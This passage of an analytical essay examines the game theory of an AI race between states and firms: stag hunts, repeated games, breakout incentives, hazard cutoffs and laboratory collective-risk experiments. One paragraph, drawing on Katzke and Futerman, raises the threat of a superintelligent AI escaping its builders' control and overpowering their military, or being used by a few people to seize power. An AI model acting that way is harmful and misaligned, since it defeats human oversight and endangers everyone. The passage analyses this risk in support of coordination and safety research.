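In a stag hunt, belief in a race can be enough to cause one. In Grace's version, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 80 per cent likely to hold back too. If both sides put that chance at 70 per cent, each expects a payoff of −3 from holding back and −2.5 from racing, so both race and conclude that they were right to be suspicious. If both start at 90 per cent, with the same payoffs and technology, each expects −1 from holding back and −1.5 from racing, so both hold back and conclude that they were right to trust.

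The existence of a race therefore doesn't show that restraint was impossible. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Developers may likewise be racing even though it's a bad strategy that their incentives don't reward. She adds that people who assume their rivals are immovably committed to winning use this as a reason to give up on coordination. If everyone gives up, nobody makes the attempts that could show the assumption is wrong.

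Well before the present boom, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They granted that the talk partly reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

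By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), he argued that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI is largely "a fiction", because there is no race unless both sides are trying to win. He also argued that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story, and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

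Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The article also describes how American companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

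The companies' stake in the story is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false. Published plans are also weak evidence about what a government does in secret. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. "Fiction" is therefore a reasonable word for the claim that Beijing is running a crash programme to build superintelligence first, but too strong for the claim that Chinese and American developers compete.

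*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also concludes that China doesn't yet appear determined to race, but warns that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative becomes widely accepted. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, reviewing the literature on an "AI cold war", report critics' concern that such talk creates self-reinforcing militarisation. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, goes further. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection argues that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

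Describing the situation accurately matters more than the warning about self-fulfilling belief suggests, because that warning applies only if the situation is a stag hunt or something close to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever they believe about each other, so talk of a race would change nothing.

There is little direct evidence that the rhetoric has changed Chinese behaviour. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one remark, and American chip controls would have given Beijing a reason to speed up even if no American politician had mentioned a race. But the controls came partly from the belief that whoever built AGI first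 would gain a lasting advantage, so that belief may have affected Chinese behaviour more through the policies it inspired than through the rhetoric.

### Kennedy's forecast

At his news conference in March 1963, Kennedy also explained why he kept working for a test ban. He was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons.

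Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy said that the bomb might spread to many more "unless we are successful", so the low count doesn't prove him wrong, although people often cite his numbers as a failed prediction that the spread was inevitable. His warning may even have helped to prevent what he feared, because the fear that dozens of countries would get the bomb gave Washington and Moscow a common reason to stop them. Fear that a rival will race, however, is a reason to race.

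The count does refute the stronger claim that every country able to build a bomb will build one. West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden all had the industry to build one but did not.

There are several explanations, with different implications for AI. One is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. But countries that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to join, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal. The test ban explains little. France and China refused to sign it, and India, which did sign, tested its first device underground in 1974, which the ban allowed.

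Another explanation is American protection, which gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb of their own. It doesn't account for neutral Sweden, which had a weapons programme and dropped it. Perhaps most countries saw little use for a weapon that was expensive and would alarm their neighbours. In that case Kennedy's numbers were too high from the start, because they included countries that could build a bomb but didn't want one.

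If demand was low, most of these countries were never in a prisoner's dilemma, and their restraint is weak evidence that states would hold back from a technology that every major power wants. Countries that wanted the bomb but stopped pursuing it are more informative. South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and abandoned it under pressure from the United States, on which it depended for its defence. Neither the United States nor China has comparable leverage over the other.

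## Are there conditions under which no agreement to hold back can last?

The strongest argument that the United States and China could never keep an agreement on AI starts from the fact that no one has the leverage over them that Washington had over South Korea.

### No authority above states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz called the international system an *anarchy*, meaning that it has no central authority, not that it is chaotic. He also assumed that states seek to survive, whatever else they want. He concluded that each state has to look after itself because it "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*). The argument applies even when two leaders get on well, because each has to allow for the other's successor.

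John Mearsheimer extended this reasoning to international institutions. He argued that they have little effect of their own, because powerful states shape them to suit their interests and ignore them when those interests change. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied by asking why major states put resources into institutions that make no difference. Mearsheimer attributed this to American policymakers' ideological dislike of realism, which led them to overrate institutions. That explanation is weak, because many governments that don't share the American outlook also invest in institutions.

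Anarchy, the absence of a world government, doesn't by itself show that agreements must fail. No court can punish a state that cheats, but other states can. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest checking whether Waltz's conclusions follow from his premises, since his critics tend to find a wider range of political possibilities than he did. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz accepted that a theory stops applying when the conditions it assumes have changed, though he doubted that they had.

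### Punishing a cheat later

Suppose two rivals repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for these payoffs: the reward (3), the punishment (1), the temptation (5) and the sucker's payoff (0).

In a single round, both should race. But suppose each rival follows a rule called *grim trigger*: hold back until the other side races, then race forever. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Holding back forever is worth

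3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Racing brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Each round must therefore count for at least half as much as the one before it. For other payoffs, the threshold is (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment), where these are 5, 3 and 1 in this example.

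This is a simple case of the *folk theorem*, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, explain that the players must not know which round is the last. If they do know, both will race in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since both will race in the last round anyway, the threat of doing so can't deter either of them from racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both race from the start.

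Repeated interaction resolves Waltz's worry as long as a cheated state can still retaliate. It is doubtful that a state could do so in Grace's prisoner's dilemma, where a side that races alone takes all ten of its rival's units and leaves the rival nothing to fight with.

### A race that ends the game

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay published in February 2026, argues that a pause could work only if the game continued indefinitely, each side could verify that the other was complying, pausing were the rational choice, and uncertainty favoured caution. It argues that none of these conditions holds.

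His central claim is that the AI race has an *absorbing state*, a condition that can't be reversed once anyone reaches it. At some level of capability, he argues, the leader's advantage reinforces itself and its rivals have to give in. Owning a nuclear weapon, by contrast, doesn't win a war, and anyone who used one would face retaliation within minutes. Reaching the AI threshold would itself decide the contest, and a country could do it in secret. Punishment would then come too late, and every country would know this in advance.

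The folk theorem can apply even to a game that is certain to end eventually. The author wrongly claims that cooperation requires a positive probability that the game goes on forever. He concludes that the theorem can't apply if somebody has, say, a 10 per cent chance of reaching the threshold in each round, because the probability that nobody ever does is zero. But a constant chance that the game ends acts like impatience. At 10 per cent, a player who would otherwise care equally about every round multiplies the next round's payoff by 0.9, the one after by 0.81, and so on. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, restraint can last as long as the chance of ending is at most 50 per cent per round, provided neither side can affect when the game ends or what it gets when it does.

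According to a footnote in the essay, the folk theorem can apply to a game that ends by chance, which contradicts the main text. The footnote's better point is that the AI race would end because one player chose to win it.

Abraham and colleagues model a race that ends when somebody builds AGI. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose being first is worth 20 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. That increase is worth 6. If AGI built at the faster pace lowers both countries' payoffs by 3, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

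But the countries also earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. Suppose each earns 2 per round if both keep to the baseline and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 3 and its rival earns nothing. The formula that Abraham and colleagues derive for grim trigger then implies that restraint holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50 per cent, so cooperation can still last in a game that is certain to end and has a winner.

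This result depends on an assumption that favours restraint. In the model, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is the same whatever the countries do, so accelerating affects who gets it but not when. The model therefore leaves out the main difficulty for the repeated-game argument, which is a *breakout*, where a party that has promised restraint secretly advances, brings AGI forward and ends the game before the other side can respond.

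### When does a breakout pay?

A party considering a breakout has to compare three outcomes. Let *Vc* be the value of continued restraint, *W* the value of a breakout that succeeds, and *Vp* the value of what follows if the rival finds out in time, such as sanctions or an open race. If *p* is the chance of succeeding before the rival can stop it, restraint holds when

*Vc* ≥ *pW* + (1 − *p*)*Vp*.

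Rearranging shows that a party would still hold back if a secret project's chance of success were no higher than (*Vc* − *Vp*) / (*W* − *Vp*). Suppose continued restraint (*Vc*) is worth 10, failure (*Vp*) 4 and winning (*W*) 30. The limit is then 6/26, or about 23 per cent. If both sides think a secret project's chance of success is higher than that, no agreement to hold back can last with these payoffs, even if both would prefer restraint to an open race.

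Danger changes the limit, because the winner of a race to build unsafe AI might not survive. The table counts a disaster as worth zero:

| Chance that winning ends in disaster | Value of a successful breakout | Highest chance of success at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 23% |
| 25% | 22.5 | 32% |
| 50% | 15 | 55% |
| Two thirds or more | 10 or less | Any |

If the risk of disaster is two thirds, a breakout certain to succeed is worth no more than restraint, so nobody has a reason to cheat even if inspectors would never notice. Danger would also make an open race worse. If a 50 per cent risk of disaster also cut the value of failure from 4 to 2, the limit would rise from 55 to 62 per cent. These figures assume that each side believes in the danger, which is a separate problem.

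If the winner's prize is infinite, restraint fails whenever a breakout has any chance of success. *The Jackpot Jinx*, an earlier essay by the same author as *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, used infinite payoffs, which its author later called a mistake. The size of a finite prize depends on how much one thinks a lead is worth, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable. In a calibration from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the more advanced milestone first after the pause ends. Such a breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is enough to win.

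A breakout's chance of success depends on the *detection lag*, the time between its start and its discovery, and on how long the rival then has to act. The author argues that the lag can't be made short enough. He says a secret project to build superintelligence could look exactly like safety research until it crossed the threshold, so no amount of monitoring could assure one side that the other was complying.

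That may be true of monitoring software. But with the first set of numbers, restraint requires the other side to stop at least 77 per cent of breakouts, not confidence that nobody is cheating. Similarly, the two generals can coordinate well enough once they stop demanding certainty. A reader said that a ban on the most advanced chip factories and giant data centres would make checking simple, if painful. The author agreed that hardware is much easier to check but doubted that a limit on computing power would reliably limit capability. His argument doesn't settle whether inspectors could stop enough breakouts, which is partly an engineering question.

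A stronger part of the essay describes a ratchet in which secret progress makes the threshold easier to reach, cheating becomes more tempting, and the expectation that the agreement will fail later makes it fail sooner. Suppose each round of restraint is worth 1 and the next round counts for 0.9, so restraint that lasts forever is worth 10. If both sides expect a race, worth 4, to begin next round, holding back now is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and a breakout is worth attempting once its chance of success passes 2.3 per cent. If restraint would otherwise last forever, the chance would have to pass 23 per cent. So if both sides could see that it would later do so, restraint would end when the chance passed 2.3 per cent.

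This is a serious threat to any pause during which cheating gets easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives one reason this might happen: a pause freezes the frontier while computing power keeps growing, so a secret project launched later can catch up faster. But the unravelling isn't inevitable, because the argument for it assumes that both sides foresee the change and don't tighten monitoring or revise the deal before the danger point.

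### Does uncertainty favour racing?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* also makes an argument that is meant to work even if nobody knows any of these probabilities. It applies *minimax regret*, the rule of picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best choice in the same circumstances.

With the values used above, and zero for a party that loses to the other side's breakout, the regrets are:

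| Circumstances | Hold back | Break out | Regret from holding back | Regret from breaking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back, and a breakout would succeed | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Rival holds back, but would stop a breakout | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Rival breaks out, and would win unless the other side did too | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The largest regret is 20 for holding back and 6 for breaking out, so under the rule an actor should break out, as the author claims. He also claims that no rational actor could choose to pause "regardless of how dangerous they think superintelligence might be". But if winning has a 50 per cent chance of disaster, its payoff falls from 30 to 15, and the largest regret from holding back falls to 5. That is less than 6, so under the same rule the actor should hold back.

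The author could reply that the chance of disaster is unknown, so the table should have a separate row for a breakout that succeeds and ends in disaster. The regret from breaking out in that row would be 10, still less than 20. But the answer would then depend entirely on how bad a disaster is. If extinction counts as −15, because it is worse than losing to a rival, the largest regret from breaking out is 25, and holding back is the better choice under the rule. In the comments, the author accepted that his model assumes winning has positive value and that a winner who might be destroyed holds something more like a lottery ticket.

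Minimax regret is also a strange rule to use when inspectors are known to be good. Suppose they would stop 99 breakouts out of 100. A breakout would then be worth 4.26 on average and holding back 10, but a breakout would still be the minimax-regret choice in the original table, because the rule ignores probabilities. The author is also wrong to call holding back "robustly dominated". An option is dominated only if another does at least as well in every case and better in some, and holding back does better in the second row.

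The essay ends by tentatively suggesting that countries could develop AI together, so that no single country reached the threshold first. This would reduce the reward for a breakout, so even the essay seems to allow that the payoffs behind its argument could change.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

The values 10, 4 and 30 are only illustrations. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh derive the value of restraint and of racing from how quickly two firms develop AI, how their profits depend on it, and how dangerous it is.

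In the model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (a full race) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which includes things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster arrives, and it stays the same or rises as the gap between capability and safety grows.

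A firm's profits grow at rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at rate β, which is smaller than α, for each unit of its rival's. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both *pace*, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no risk.

This gives the lower of two cutoffs. Racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth, so it is worth the risk to both firms only if the hazard is below that figure. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth, which is more than in the first case because its rival doesn't slow down too. If the hazard is above that figure, the leader still gains by slowing down for a while.

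Since the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing forever worth the same as it is under the actual, changing risk. In their example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last | Is lasting restraint possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
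| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | No, while the risks and profits stay as they are |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing | Yes, but it depends on what each firm expects |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy | Yes, if the firms don't start too far ahead of safety |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region, and a discount rate on future profits, *r*, of 3. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each of them and racing forever 0.34, relative to their initial profits, so both would rather pace. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Because the leader does slightly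 better by racing, a race can continue even though both firms want it to end, which is what "difficult" means in the model.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so the situation is closer to Deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. With a hazard of 0.3, for example, racing is worth 0.43 to each firm, while pacing is still worth 0.40. Permanent pacing can't last because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a permanent race by racing.

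The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so the public may see things very differently. A disaster that killed millions of people would count only as the end of both firms' income. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they considered the harm to everyone else. "Impossible" in the first row therefore means impossible for two firms that ignore this harm.

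The claim that racing is the only possible outcome below the lower cutoff is stronger than the claim that permanent pacing fails there. Fudenberg and Koh prove the stronger claim for firms that start level with each other and with safety, but only if *r* plus the effective hazard is greater than (α² + β²) / (α − β). In the example, *r* is 3 and the hazard must be below 0.5, so the sum is below 3.5. The proof requires more than 5, so it doesn't apply. Permanent pacing still fails, but the theorem doesn't rule out the firms slowing down for a time or in some other pattern.

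Restraint can also come too late, because if capability is already ahead of safety, stopping doesn't remove the risk until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety only if it took no more than about 0.12 units of time. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to increase its profits about sevenfold if its rival stands still. If the wait is longer, both firms do better by racing, even under the strategies that would otherwise lead them to pace. In the model, this can happen in the upper region too.

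### How much delay can an agreement survive?

So far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can develop a model in secret for a fixed period before releasing it. During that period the firm can race while its rival paces. When the rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the length of the period, which it keeps even if both race from then on.

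They calculate a maximum lag, *L\**, beyond which the firms can't sustain pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, cheating is worth 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*), where *L* is the lag. This rises from about 0.345 when there is no delay to 0.417 when the delay is very long. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. The same calculation with other hazards gives:

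| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

If the hazard is between the cutoffs and the lag is too long, both firms want to pace but neither can rely on the other to do so. This barrier is fully structural, since new chief executives would face the same temptation to race, but it would disappear if the firms could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could help by revealing progress before a model's release. The table shows that quick detection matters most when the hazard is moderate. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last without quick detection, but if development is hidden, a joint race can last too. A firm that is level with its rival can't reduce the hazard by slowing down alone, because the hazard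 depends on whichever firm is ahead.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related problem in which a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long enough, both firms may race until disaster occurs. If it is usually short enough, they always stop eventually. In a later version of the paper, the average overshoot is roughly on the scale of the average delay.

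Faster detection can also backfire. Each firm would like its rival to stop first, and a firm that expects to learn quickly of a stop loses little by waiting for one. This matters if each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Making detection somewhat faster can then rule out the good outcome, although further improvements make it possible again.

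Public statements give some evidence about which region real companies are in. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, their companies are probably not below the lower cutoff, where firms prefer to race together. But their answers committed them to nothing, and neither man expected to face a pause that included every competitor.

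### More than two players, and states

With more than two developers, one reckless company may be enough to prevent restraint. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. They all end up choosing the same level of restriction, and the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine which levels can last. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh show in a footnote to *Racing to Ruin* that their limit on how far firms will race can extend to any number of firms if everyone sees immediately when one of them stops, but their firms all have the same payoffs. A larger group may be harder to hold together mainly because it is more likely to include somebody who cares less about the danger.

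UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it, so dropping out doesn't keep a firm safe. But in the same model, a firm that can convincingly commit to developing AI slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

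Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but for relations between states, the biggest omission from their model is decisive advantage. A lead in the model raises one firm's profits and lowers the other's, but never allows the leader to eliminate its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers two states, one of which may soon have that power. The other state may attack first because it can't be sure the leader would leave it alone, so the leader has a reason to signal that it would use its advantage with restraint.

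The threat of attack could also help hold an agreement together. In the breakout condition, suppose discovery leads to a war worth −10 to the cheat, instead of a race worth 4. Restraint then holds up to a 50 per cent chance of success, rather than 23 per cent. But governments would have to carry out the threat on imperfect evidence, and a false alarm could start a war between two states that had both kept the agreement.

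## Does it matter whether the rivals believe in the danger?

If rivals believed that winning the race would probably ruin the winner, they would hold back without a threat of war. Several writers argue that any government that understood superintelligence would believe this, so informed self-interest favours restraint.

### Why a race might defeat itself

People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions and argue that they are reasons not to race.

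One danger is war. An AI that could defeat any military could also disable China's nuclear deterrent, so China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but its size would make that hard. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side could spare time for safety.

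Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because it could then use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. A good reply is that a lead large enough for this would also be large enough to frighten China, perhaps into attacking. Still, an attack is far from certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

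Another danger is losing control of the AI. If it could defeat every army, it could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI also improved too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave little time to make it safe. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to take over their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would protect democracy.

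Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this reply has some merit, but say that making AI do what its developers intend removes only one of the dangers. It would not stop someone from misusing the AI or a frightened rival from starting a war.

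Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended ranking clear.) With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 80 per cent in Grace's stag hunt. Both sets of payoffs are invented.

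Another of their examples shows that believing in the danger may not be enough to make a country stop. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It goes ahead because that carries the smaller risk. The result depends heavily on the assumption that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction. If the United States thought it less than about 44 per cent as bad, and China were equally likely to lose control, the United States would do better to stop.

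### How bad does a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a self-interested state would join a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that pauses still develops AI, but with every precaution, so it can still build superintelligence first.

The model uses these quantities:

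- Δ is a state's lead in capability, which is negative for the state that is behind.
- σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes.
- *P* is a state's chance of being first if both make the same choice. It equals 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), or 50 per cent for level rivals.
- *s* is the chance that superintelligence built by a racing state is safe. The paper sets it at 0.85. If a pausing state builds it, it is always safe.
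- *B* is the boost from racing, (1 − *s*)/σ. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of being first by e^*B*.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, which falls on both states whoever causes it.

If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

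If its rival races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *P*)(e^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with σ at 0.1, two evenly matched rivals that both pause each have an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −*C*, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which falls to 0.5 when *C* is about 1.59. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing only if *C* is at least 1.59. If the rival races, *C* must be at least 8.86.

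The thresholds change if one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice:

| What is stable | Level rivals | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the other races | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

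So a clear leader can pause without trusting its rival. The state behind may race because it has little other chance of winning, even though a catastrophe would hurt it just as much. Fudenberg and Koh use hazard cutoffs to divide the possibilities for companies in a similar way, but in a race between states a disaster can be far worse than losing.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* is 0.7, evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause once *C* reaches 0.81. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

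The model favours the moratorium by assuming that pausing removes all risk. If AI built during a pause still had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing brought the same gain in speed, the first threshold for level rivals would rise from 1.59 to about 2.7. The 15 per cent risk from racing is also the paper's assumption, based on surveys of experts. The model therefore shows only that a moratorium can serve both states' interests.

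### Racing with full knowledge of the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team knows exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. With probability *s* the AI works, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

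A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. A disaster gives everybody 0, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The expected gain and the expected loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*) means less safety (*s*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution.

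The other two cases have longer formulas. With μ at 2, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a shortcut is worth taking. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

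There are exceptions. When capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. The model concerns knowledge of rivals' progress, so it does not show that checking whether they are keeping an agreement would be harmful.

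The teams in this model race despite knowing the risk, partly because no outcome is worse for them than a rival's complete victory at an enmity of 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes that limit by letting *C* rise above 0. In both models, level rivals race when a catastrophe is no worse than losing everything. The models differ on whether states could regard a catastrophe as much worse, which is not a question mathematics can settle.

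Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Their model leaves out agreements to depart from the equilibrium, although they mention that such agreements are possible. It therefore describes what happens without coordination but doesn't show that coordination must fail.

### Groups that know what they stand to lose

In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell everyone how large the danger is and see whether they cooperate. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups could reach a shared target when everybody would suffer from missing it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and contributed €0, €2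 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

A player who contributed a fair share of €20 had €20 left to take home. If nobody contributed, a player could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent, and only €4 when it was 90 per cent. Giving up was therefore sensible at the lowest risk. At the highest risk, everyone did much better if the group succeeded, but only about half the groups did. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups across the experiment missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail because the players had already contributed most of the money needed.

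Anna Dreber, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told IPS that failed groups might learn to do better if they played again. Rivals building superintelligence may not get to try again if they fail to coordinate.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report an experiment in which fear of a known danger threshold made successful cooperation "virtually assured". Uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would do made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments, but adds that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

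### Why an uncertain threshold changes the game

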